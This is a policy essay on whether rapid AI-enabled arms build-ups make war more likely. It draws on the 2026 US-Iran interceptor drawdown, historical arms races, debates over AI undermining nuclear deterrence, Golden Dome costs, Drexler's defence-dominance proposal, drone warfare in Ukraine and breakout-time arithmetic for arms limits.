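The United States used up much of its interceptor stock stopping Iran's missiles. In the first week, Hegseth said there was "no shortage" of munitions (Bloomberg's *Hegseth Says the US Has No Shortage of Munitions for Iran War* (2026)). By late July, CSIS estimated that the United States had used about 65 per cent of its Patriots and half its THAAD interceptors. CNN's estimate, reported in Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026), was half the Patriots and nearly 80 per cent of the THAADs. On the CSIS figures, as few as 759 advanced Patriots remained. A new one arrives about three and a half years after the Pentagon signs a contract, and at 183 a year, replacing the losses would take nearly eight years. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished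 Interceptor Inventories* that the shortage could weaken the United States in a war with China. The administration has asked for $95 billion for munitions in its next defence budget, which should raise production.

By these numbers, the United States had roughly one advanced Patriot or THAAD interceptor for each Iranian missile before the war. Against the November estimate of Iran's missiles, it had between 0.4 and 0.7 per missile. The calculation leaves out Israeli and Arab interceptors, and Iran also lost launchers, ships and senior commanders. But by Rubio's measure, the war has so far worsened the balance of stocks for the United States while slowing Iran's production. In December 2026, peace talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

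### What separates the wars from the rest

| Build-up | Pace | What the rival could see | Expected cost of attacking | Could force stop it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to 1914 | Great Programme over about four years | Army laws and railways | A war on two fronts | Yes, but only by winning a major war | War |
| US Navy, 1940–41 | 70 per cent more tonnage authorised | A public law and a rough timetable | Very high | No | War |
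| Iran, 2025–26 | Dozens to over 100 missiles a month | Plants, but not exact output | Missile attacks on bases and allies | Only in part | War |
| German navy, 1906–12 | Three, then four large ships a year | Ships, but not the pace of orders | A European war | Probably, for some years | No preventive attack |
| Soviet arsenal, 1949–54 | Doubled about every ten months | Very little | Europe overrun, later American cities | Doubtful | No war |
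| China, 1963–64 | First bomb | Some sites | A wider war in Asia | For a few years at most | No war |
| China since 2020 | Tripled in about four years | Silos, but not warheads | Nuclear retaliation | No | No war so far |

The speed of a buildup doesn't by itself explain much about whether war follows. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew faster than the Russian army or the American navy, and no war followed. But it started from almost nothing, so even with rapid growth it stayed far behind the American arsenal for years.

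Arming openly didn't reliably keep the peace either, contrary to what Debs and Monteiro's model predicts. Russia and the United States passed their arms programmes as public laws, so Moltke in Germany and Nagano in Japan could see how long they had before the balance turned against them. Poor visibility caused a different problem in Britain, which overestimated the German fleet and built too many ships in response.

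Eisenhower and Johnson held back from attacking because they expected severe consequences. Tojo attacked despite similar expectations and the prospect that force would fail. The limited success of the 2025 strikes also did not prevent the attack of 2026. Leaders who feel cornered may accept worse odds than an outside observer would.

The threatened state's ability to build up its own forces in response fits these cases somewhat better. Britain could outbuild Germany, and the United States could outbuild both the Soviet Union in the 1950s and China in the 1960s. Germany could not easily pay for another army expansion in 1914, and Japan could never match American shipyards. The United States in 2026 is a partial exception, because it could afford far more interceptors but would have waited years for them. Seven cases cannot establish a rule, and such differences are easy to find in hindsight,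 but the cases suggest that a slow response can be dangerous even for a rich state.

A reader who started with the wars would also overestimate how much fear of decline explains. Wars leave memoirs, inquiries and captured archives full of remarks like Moltke's, and historians have good reason to search them for causes. The race of 1887–93 left a much smaller record because it did not end in war. Moltke's call for war in December 1912 had no immediate result, and American officials said similar things in 1950 and 1954 without starting a war. A study that collected only the remarks made before wars would make them look like a reliable warning. The statistical studies avoid part of this problem by including disputes that ended peacefully.

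## Could a rapid build-up defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A state that could destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons would no longer have to fear retaliation. A rapid build-up could achieve this only if the state built faster and more cheaply than its rival could respond. A rival only months behind in AI could probably keep its deterrent, while one many years behind might not. In either case, the attempt could make nuclear war more likely.

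### The argument that only cost stands in the way

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things that an attacker would have to achieve together to defeat a nuclear deterrent. It would have to stop the rival from launching on warning, which means firing missiles before any enemy warhead lands. It would have to find and destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survived. Its leaders would have to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that none of this is physically impossible, but that it has cost too much.

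His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The state buying interceptors spends $10 to cancel every $1, so its rival can outbuild it. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, that state would spend only 10 cents to cancel every $1. A state planning a first strike could then afford enough interceptors to stop the missiles that survived its strike.

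Pimpale bases the expected savings on the accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and AI could do most of that work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production and launches. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by 50 to 70 per cent. Total costs fall a hundredfold in Pimpale's example, but even a tenfold fall would also require production and launch costs to drop by 68 to 80 per cent.

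Cheaper parts could make up some of the difference. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. But a state that ordered 100,000 identical interceptors would spend little on design per interceptor even without AI, so most of the cost would be production. Pimpale accepts that making that many depends on practical factory knowledge that AI may not be able to provide.

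*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, is set in the mid-2030s, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. Pimpale thinks the attacker's best chance would be a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of the rival's weapons would be in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons at known locations and only a handful of submarines would be at sea. He doubts that any defence could stop an intact arsenal, but after such an attack the defences would have to stop perhaps a few dozen surviving missiles.

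His timetable already looks slow for software. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks alone in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He is less sure about the design of physical hardware, where AI was much weaker when he wrote.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, so whether a rapid build-up could defeat a nuclear deterrent depends heavily on undersea sensing. Pruet and colleagues imagined the field advancing ten times faster from 2030, but that figure is an assumption, and they say that nobody can yet put numbers on AI's effect on military science. They point to researchers who are already using AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance of a hull from background noise. AI has also shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive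 magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Faster research would also help states hide their submarines.

Other changes began before the current AI boom. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better accuracy and sensing were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Drawing on their work, Pimpale suggests that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He thinks governments have been willing to start wars that kill that many people. But the death toll would be that low only if the strike worked. If it failed, the rival would probably retaliate against cities.

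### Reasons to doubt a disarming strike

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI could not give leaders high confidence that a disarming strike would succeed. An attacker could not rehearse the strike against the real target, so thousands of steps would have to work the first time. It could estimate its chances only from simulations built on assumptions it could not check. An air traffic system is also very complex, but controllers run it every day and can fix what goes wrong.

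Even a small chance of missing each submarine can add up to a large chance of missing at least one. Suppose the rival has twelve submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has only a 54 per cent chance of finding all twelve (0.95^12). The table shows how this chance changes with the quality of the search and the number of submarines at sea.

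| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all 4 | Chance of finding all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Pimpale's peacetime attack is closer to the middle column, so his case depends heavily on surprise. A rival that became suspicious could send more submarines to sea. Sam Winter-Levy said in an 80,000 Hours interview that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine probably couldn't achieve a meaningful victory.

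The searches may not be independent. A new sensor that could find one submarine might find them all, in which case the chance of finding all twelve could approach 95 per cent. But a failure would then be much worse, because a sensor that missed one submarine would probably miss the whole fleet.

Missile defence could compensate for some of the attacker's misses, and having many interceptors would help. Pimpale gives each of America's 44 interceptors for long-range missiles a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If 30 single-warhead missiles survived a first strike, an attacker that fired eight such interceptors at each would have a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, assuming interceptor failures are independent. That would take only 240 interceptors. If each missile also released ten decoys that looked just like warheads, the attacker would need 2,640 for the same chance.

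Fearon also cites Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Geist argues that no computer could combine readings from enough sensors into a picture reliable enough for a disarming strike, and that defenders can make the task harder at will by adding decoys. This argument may be weaker than it seems, because mathematical results about what computers cannot solve often concern exact answers or the hardest cases, and an attacker might need only a good enough answer in one case. Fearon relies mainly on the more modest claim that the attacker would lack too much information.

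Randomisation sets a firmer limit on what AI can predict. If a submarine commander chooses a patrol area by tossing a coin, no AI can predict the choice beforehand, though sensors might still follow the submarine as it leaves port.

Fearon doubts that even a perfect missile shield would end the threat of retaliation, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. It could place them in advance on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. It could also move submarines to large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where an enemy navy could not follow. But a government that discovered a foreign nuclear weapon near one of its cities might well treat it as an act of war.

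Leaders have also passed up opportunities that looked better than these. According to Pimpale, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. A secret American study in 1983 suggested that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack. The episode shows that submarines can be easier to find than their owners hope, and that governments want far more than a good chance of success before risking nuclear war.

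### The price of a missile shield

Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, gives some idea of current costs. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than 60 per cent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is over $70 billion for each of those ten targets. CBO also warned that a full-scale attack by a major power could overwhelm the system.

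The Pentagon says its own programme will cost $185 billion over ten years. That figure is not directly comparable with CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate, because CBO priced "one illustrative approach" rather than the administration's plan, as PBS News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) notes. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its design.

The Pentagon's first goals are also much narrower than those in Trump's order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a first stage, due by 2028, that would connect existing systems to stop a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a smaller hostile state. A second stage, with newer technology, is due by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

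The Golden Dome programme may run out of money first. By August it had committed 90 per cent of its funds, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the programme's head warned it would probably end without more money. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve the next $18 billion.

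Space interceptors look more practical than they did in the 1980s. The nuclear weapons expert Jeffrey Lewis told Scientific American that the best argument against them then was that nobody could launch the thousands of satellites required, and that this is no longer true. The remaining difficulty is that an interceptor has to reach a missile while its engines are still burning, and they burn for a few minutes at most. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far away.

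*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates how many orbiting interceptors the United States would need against 110 missiles launched together from the densest of China's new silo fields. With fairly realistic interceptors and 30 seconds to detect the launch and respond, it would need about 27,300, or roughly 250 for each missile, to have just one within reach of each. They would cost $118 billion to build and launch. Each year a fifth would fall out of orbit or fail, and replacing them would cost another $24 billion.

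Cheaper manufacturing alone would not reduce the total much. Of the $4.3 million that each satellite costs in this estimate, about $3 million is the price of launching it, so even free hardware would save only 30 per cent. The $1.3 million allowed for hardware is already deliberately low, whereas one of the US Navy's existing SM-3 Block IIA interceptors costs nearly $30 million.

But launches could become much cheaper. A launch reportedly costs SpaceX about a fifth of what it charges customers. If the government paid only that amount and AI cut hardware costs to a tenth, the whole constellation would cost about $20 billion, which a great power could easily afford.

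China could then respond by building missiles whose engines burn for less than the 190 seconds that the estimate assumes. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would need to weigh only 5 per cent more. Against such missiles, the same formula implies that the United States would need about 130,000 interceptors instead of 27,300. China would have to pay for the new missiles and might need years to install them, but the United States would have to launch nearly five times as many satellites.

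Attacking the satellites might be even cheaper. A 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that undefended interceptors in orbit would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons used to attack them. Lair and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite weapons China and Russia have tested probably cost much more than those in the study.

### Could the weaker side keep up?

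Pimpale reverses the cost-exchange ratio by assuming that AI cuts the leader's costs while its rival's stay the same. That assumption requires a long lead. If AI reduced the cost of weapons tenfold over five years, at a steady rate, and the rival followed the same path seven months later, roughly the lead that Pimpale gives the United States over China, the rival would pay only about 1.3 times as much for the same weapon at any given time. It would have to be five years behind to pay ten times as much.

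But if the tenfold fall took a single year, a seven-month delay would leave the rival paying almost four times as much. Abrupt progress would therefore be much more dangerous to a deterrent than steady progress. Pimpale also expects the leader's AI to help improve itself, and thinks secrecy could slow the leaks that now keep rival laboratories close in capability. Either could widen a lead that at first looked harmless.

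Pimpale treats Russia only as a possible target, because it has little AI industry of its own. He expects Russia to depend on freely available models several years behind the best. But in late 2026 the best freely available models were only some months behind, so a shortage of money and modern factories may be a bigger problem for Russia than a lack of good AI.

A state that has fallen behind also has an easier task than its rival, because it only needs enough of its own weapons to survive and doesn't have to match the leader's arsenal. It can also choose the cheapest way to do this. In Pimpale's example, the attacker gains the advantage once a $100,000 interceptor can stop a $1 million missile. But if a $10,000 decoy uses up one of those interceptors, the defender has the ten-to-one cost advantage instead. Pimpale's argument works only if AI also makes it cheap to tell decoys from real weapons.

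His argument is stronger when the contest is over who can build more weapons. He argues that earlier arms races ended in treaties because both sides found them too expensive. If AI makes the race cheap for only the leading state, that state has much less reason to stop. A lagging state might replace its missiles once to counter a new defence, but it could not do so every two years.

A build-up would take time as well as money. Pimpale thinks a state could go from a large enough AI lead to a disarming capability in two to five years. But he allows three to five years to build the missile defences that he says make the scheme viable, so the two-year estimate works only if construction starts before the state has that lead. Such defences would also be difficult to build in secret, as he accepts, so the rival would probably have years of warning.

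Building more submarines could take that long, but simpler measures are much faster. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie Endowment colleague Nikita Lalwani suggested to Rodriguez that states could cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, drive real ones faster and play recordings of submarine noise underwater. If such measures cut the chance of finding each submarine from 95 to 80 per cent, the chance of finding all four at sea in a surprise attack would fall from 81 to 41 per cent.

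The rival might not know it needed to do any of this. Winter-Levy points out that a state could suddenly become much better at finding launchers in images and signals it already collects, without building anything visible. He expects the danger to be greatest when AI gives states new advantages faster than their rivals can adapt. But even with better analysis, an attacker without much larger missile defences would still be exposed to any weapon it had missed.

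### The danger of trying

Governments will have to act before they know whether Pimpale or Fearon is right. Pimpale expects that if major powers merely believe AI threatens their deterrents, they will have reasons to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, and threaten each other's satellites and AI industries. Fearon also warns that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could be dangerous. He thinks a deliberate attack out of the blue is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

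Launch on warning protects missiles in silos but makes false alarms far more dangerous. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a government has one serious false alarm a year and a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a real attack. Over 20 years, it would have an 18 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by accident. A policy with risks close to that would make sense only if a disarming attack were quite likely without it.

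Missile defence may create a similar problem. Lair and colleagues found that space interceptors work much better if they can respond within 15 seconds of a launch, which would leave too little time for a person to decide whether to fire. Such a system might shoot at a peaceful space launch. A rival could also make it waste interceptors by firing cheap rockets that look like missiles.

Some of the likely Russian and Chinese responses are more dangerous than others. Soviet scientists planned an "asymmetric response" to American missile defences in the 1980s, and Chinese officials reportedly said they would do the same. One part of the Soviet plan was to adapt the country's nuclear forces by adding warheads or using faster-burning missiles. Lair and colleagues consider these measures mostly harmless to stability. They worry more about the other part, attacking the defences themselves.

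Both countries have developed lasers that can dazzle satellites. Russia said in 2019 that it had deployed its version, Peresvet, with at least five divisions of mobile missiles. American officials say that Russia is also working on a nuclear weapon for low Earth orbit, which could disable satellites across a wide area. Such weapons could damage early-warning satellites as well as interceptors. In a crisis, the United States might interpret an attempt to blind its missile defences as the start of a nuclear attack.

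A state that felt cornered might go further and turn to weapons that spread harm indiscriminately and don't need a missile to reach the enemy. Pimpale thinks such weapons could deter even a much more advanced state, but only by endangering the cornered state's own people and uninvolved countries.

Responses like these can outlast the programme that provoked them. Congress may stop paying for space interceptors before the United States puts any into service, but any weapons Russia or China had built to defeat them could remain in use for decades. Although the United States still has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, Fearon notes that worry about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

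## Could the same capacity make rivals more secure?

Rivals that can quickly build attack weapons can also quickly build defences. If both built enough defences, and each could check what the other had built, neither would gain much by striking first or by racing. Eric Drexler has argued for this outcome. He makes a good case that it would be safer than an arms race, but a weaker case that two rivals could reach it, because factories that can mass-produce defences can usually mass-produce attack weapons too.

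### Drexler's late pivot

Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, accepts that governments will keep competing for now, but he wants them to prepare to change course once AI has made the race too dangerous to continue. Analysts in rival countries would work out the plans in advance and discuss them informally. When the danger became obvious, governments would agree on ways to inspect each other's forces and would use AI to design and deploy defences in bulk. Drexler thinks this could take years rather than decades, and perhaps only months.

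Drexler gives governments two reasons to prefer this to trying to win. One, which he argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), is that no state can know how fast AI will advance, what its rivals have hidden or how a war between AI-equipped forces would go.

The other is wealth. Drexler, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, considers economies that grow a thousandfold, and assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth about as much as the one before. A state that starts with half of today's wealth and ends with 90 per cent of the larger total would then get only about 9 per cent more benefit from the growth than if it had ended with half. But Drexler concedes in a footnote elsewhere that his figures may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy, and states also fight over territory, status and safety.

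Drexler's most unusual claim is that defence can succeed even if each defensive weapon is less effective than each attacking one. If it takes three defensive drones to stop one attacking drone, a state with 10,000 defenders could still be safe from 1,000 attackers. He thinks the usual debate about which technologies favour defence is misleading because its participants assume that states deploy attack and defence on a similar scale.

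But a rival with the same factories could build 10,000 attacking drones, and the defender would then need 30,000. The imbalance lasts only if the number of attack weapons stays low, and Drexler relies on verification to keep it low. In the example, 10,000 defenders can stop about 3,300 attackers. A rival that started with 1,000 and secretly made 500 more a month would pass that number in just under five months. At 5,000 a month, it would take two weeks. The production capacity that Drexler's plan requires therefore gives inspectors much less time to catch a cheat.

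### Jervis's four situations

*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler 2025) builds on a classification that the political scientist Robert Jervis published in 1978. Jervis argued that a state's ability to make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
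|---|---|---|
| **Forces look the same** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but both sides can often be safe enough |
| **Forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can pay | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

When defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own. In Richardson's model, weak reactions like these let both states' forces level off. When offensive and defensive forces look different, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying defensive ones, and an aggressor's offensive purchases warn its rivals.

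Jervis's best example is the naval settlement of 1922. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could then defend its home waters but not threaten the American mainland. The settlement lasted until Japan abandoned it in the 1930s. Few other treaties have had a similar effect, which suggests either that states seldom want their rivals to be secure or that attack and defence are usually hard to tell apart.

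Drexler thinks AI could move rivals from the most dangerous of these situations to the safest. Better defences would give defenders the advantage, and inspection would let each side see what the other's weapons could do.

### What happens when both sides build more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines whether attack gets easier or harder as both sides' forces grow. In its model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly along the front. The attacker puts as many of its forces as it can in a few places.

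Suppose the front has ten crossing points, at most 1,000 attackers can usefully fight at each, and every defender stops two attackers. The table shows what happens when the two sides have equal forces.

| Each side's force | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
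| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | None |

As both forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more of the thinly held crossings. Later the defender has enough forces to hold every crossing. From then on, even 10,000 attackers would fail against 5,000 defenders, since only 1,000 can fight at each crossing.

This supports Drexler's belief in large numbers, but a state can make up for weak defences with numbers only where it has room for them. If defenders needed as much room as attackers, at most 10,000 would fit along the front. If each of them stopped only half an attacker, half of an attacking force of 10,000 would still get through.

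Missile defence may never reach the point where growth in both sides' arsenals helps the defender. Suppose a state fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. In an attack of 100 missiles, about nine get through. If both sides build ten times as many weapons, about 90 get through. To keep the number below ten, the defender would need about 4,000 interceptors instead of the original 200. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could put up a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

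They are more hopeful about drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. But they call it plausible, though far from certain, that very large swarms would favour the defender.

Software follows the same pattern as the invasion. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the attacker has about nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25, and if each finds 90, the attacker has about nine again. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this pattern helps only defenders who invest. If the attacker finds 50 flaws while the defender still finds 10, the attacker can use about 45.

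### Have drones favoured defence in Ukraine?

Drones have made it much harder to take ground in Ukraine. Neither side has managed large-scale manoeuvre since late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, and drones threaten anyone within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) calls mechanised assaults nearly impossible.

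Attackers now suffer very heavy losses. The analysis site Re: Russia gives Ukrainian and British estimates that Russian dead and wounded rose from about 95,000 in 2022 to 415,000 in 2025, and cites a prisoner of war who said that eight attacks failed for every one that succeeded. In June 2026, it reported the Ukrainian defence minister's estimate that Russia was losing about 200 people for each square kilometre it took. At that rate, a year of losses as heavy as those of 2025 would gain Russia roughly 2,100 square kilometres, about a third of one per cent of Ukraine. The minister had reason to choose a high figure, but the slow movement of the front suggests that the actual losses per square kilometre are also very high.

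The defence has weak points. CEPA, an American think tank, judges Ukraine's "drone wall" effective but not decisive, and notes warnings that Ukrainian units are short of drones. When Russian forces lost access to the satellite internet service Starlink, a Ukrainian commander estimated that Russian drones became 20 to 40 per cent less effective. Ukrainian troops then advanced 10 to 12 kilometres in places, Re: Russia reports, though Ukraine's net gain was only about 40 square kilometres. The stalemate survived, but the episode shows that a defence that depends on another party's network can weaken suddenly. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that longer-range strikes and new mechanised attacks may be starting a new phase of the war.

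Drones that stop an advance can also attack. Open Forum's *Ukraine’s drones take the fight to Russia* describes Ukraine's drone wall as increasingly an offensive system. The zone the drones dominate was at first 5 to 10 kilometres deep, and an analyst quoted in the article wants Ukraine to extend it to at least 45 to 50 kilometres. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reports that by 2026 Ukraine's advantage in drones was also having effects in the skies above Russia.

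This helps to explain why CWPS (2025), which covers much the same technology, concluded that attack now dominates because cheap drones can do strategic damage. Both views can be right, because the balance depends on what the attacker wants. Drones make it hard to capture a village but easy to damage an airfield. In Jervis's terms, defence has the advantage in the fight for territory, but forces for attack and defence look the same. Mass production alone has therefore given Ukraine and Russia only part of the security Drexler describes.

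### The dangers of the transition

Nuclear weapons complicate the idea of a purely defensive force. Jervis counted a shield over cities as offensive because it can weaken retaliation. Suppose each of two rivals would have 100 warheads left to retaliate with if the other struck first. If one rival's shield stops 95 per cent of incoming warheads and the other's stops half, the first would suffer five hits and the second fifty. Both would be better defended than before, but the first might now think it could start a war and survive it.

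Drexler replies that deterrence is fragile and could fail catastrophically, so preserving it is a poor reason to reject a change. He also wants rivals to deploy defences together and under inspection. That would help if the two sides' defences stayed roughly level throughout, or if both sides gave up most of their missiles first. But space interceptors are costly and fast-burning missiles can outrun many of them, so the two sides' defences could easily improve at different rates.

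Drexler sees the overlap between attack and defence mainly as an advantage. Arms companies, laboratories and intelligence agencies could stay in work by switching to defensive systems, so they would have less reason to oppose the plan. But they could also switch back to offensive systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up offensive development and shift the balance between the two unpredictably.

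Drexler expects useful capabilities to arrive in a rough order: secure software, then tools for selective inspection, then greatly expanded production, and finally overwhelming numbers of verifiably defensive weapons. It is encouraging that inspection comes before mass production, but the defences come last, so for a time states could mass-produce weapons without being safe from them. Drexler accepts that one side might finish first and gain an enormous advantage, and that a rival expecting to lose might respond with extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

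Rivals moving from strong attack to strong defence could be worse off partway through than at either end. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attack advantage, states need large, expensive forces to deter each other, and any wars are big and destructive. When attack is very strong, wars are likely but tend to be quicker and smaller.

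The plan also requires governments to trust each other when they have most to fear. Drexler gives each state 95 points if both choose defence. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each might gain or lose 100, for an average of zero at even odds. He says informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose defence. But these payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone would not be enough, because even a state sure that its rival would choose defence would score higher by seeking domination.

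Fairly modest inspection could change this. Suppose that catching a cheat in time restarts the race on even terms. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of doing so, a state should choose defence only if it is about 95 per cent sure that its rival will too. If they have a one-in-two chance, it needs to be only about 53 per cent sure. Drexler's plan may therefore not need much trust, provided that inspectors can work faster than the factories.

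His own answer to distrust is "coercive cooperation", in which a government that understood the benefits of mutual defence would press its rival to accept them. It would rely more on warnings about where the race was heading than on threats of punishment, because warnings are more believable and less provocative. If the rival still refused, the government could treat the refusal as a sign of hostility and arm faster.

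The rival might see this as ordinary bullying. Drexler himself observes that in an uncertain race, building up for deterrence looks the same as seeking superiority, and calling for cooperation at the same time would not change how it looks. He also gives few details of the defences. He presents as a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", but positioning them takes time, and the rival would be acting too.

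### Is a fast passage safer than a slow one?

Drexler counts on uncertainty to discourage governments from gambling, but Sarah Kreps, in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, sees it as the main danger. Much of a country's AI progress lies in private code, data and computers, and she expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so rivals could stay unsure of each other for a long time. Her case for a faster race assumes that rivals could follow each other's progress through published tests and computing power in use.

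Kreps also hopes that AGI would help governments manage crises. Rivals could run compatible simulations of a blockade or sanctions and see how each side might respond. She admits that errors could build up if leaders trusted such systems too much, and that a government that opened up alone could lose out to one that stayed secretive.

Her main precedent is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But both arsenals were also growing very quickly in those years, so the crises could equally be evidence that building weapons quickly makes rivals less secure.

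Miles Brundage blames speed itself and points to how AI companies already behave under competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies under which they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers sometimes used to get months with a new model and now often get days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but notes that companies still release models with faults they could have found. His evidence comes from commercial products, and armed forces might be more careful, though the Pentagon's cuts to its own testing office suggest otherwise.

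If an uncertain period lasts 20 years and carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Shortening the period to five years reduces the total only if the yearly risk stays below about 4 per cent. Kreps would need to show that openness would keep the yearly risk below that level, and Brundage that haste would push it above. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

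Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in software and mathematics since then has been much closer to his timetable than to Kreps's. Governments may therefore face a fast transition whether they want one or not, and openness is the part of Kreps's proposal that they can still choose. The two agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest, since Brundage also wants safety and security standards that governments can verify around the world.

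Openness would reassure two rivals that were roughly level, but it would be dangerous if it showed that one of them was a year from a decisive lead. It would remove the doubt that Drexler thinks restrains governments, and the other rival would learn how long it had left to attack, much as Japan's navy did from the public American shipbuilding programme in 1940.

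## What could states agree on, or do alone, to make rapid arming less dangerous?

Most arms control treaties limit weapons that already exist. If a state could convert its civilian factories to making missiles within weeks, its rivals would also have to worry about weapons it had not yet built. The state could comply fully with a treaty and still be a month away from far exceeding its limits. Governments could respond with limits on production, earlier detection or forces that are harder to overwhelm. But most current proposals are about AI research, and few would slow weapons production.

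### How much warning would a state get?

Breakout time is how long a state would need to build enough weapons for a dangerous advantage after deciding to break a limit. The term became familiar through diplomacy with Iran. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal lengthened that to about a year by cutting Iran's enrichment equipment and its stock of enriched uranium. Negotiators can therefore limit capacity as well as weapons, although Iran's capacity depended on specialised equipment at a few known sites. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

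A limit gives useful warning only if building a dangerous lead takes longer than the other side needs to detect the build-up and respond. Suppose that two states agree to a limit of 10,000 drones each, that 5,000 more would give either one a dangerous lead, and that each would need four months to notice the other's build-up and start responding.

| | Time to convert factories | Drones made per month | Breakout time | Time left after a four-month delay |
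|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow factories | 6 months | 500 | 16 months | 12 months |
| Faster output | 6 months | 5,000 | 7 months | 3 months |
| Faster output and conversion | 1 month | 5,000 | 2 months | None |

Six months is the low end of Denain and Rivière's estimate for refitting a car plant. In the last row, the cheating state has its extra drones two months before the other state starts to respond.

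A victim with equally good factories could then match the cheat's output, but it would stay behind by whatever the cheat had made during the delay. A four-month delay would leave the victim 2,000 drones behind if each side could make 500 a month, and 20,000 behind if each could make 5,000. In the second case, the cheat would have three times as many drones as the victim. To keep the gap to 2,000 at the higher rate, the victim would have to cut its delay from four months to 12 days. A government could do that only if it had decided beforehand what evidence it would act on and how it would respond.

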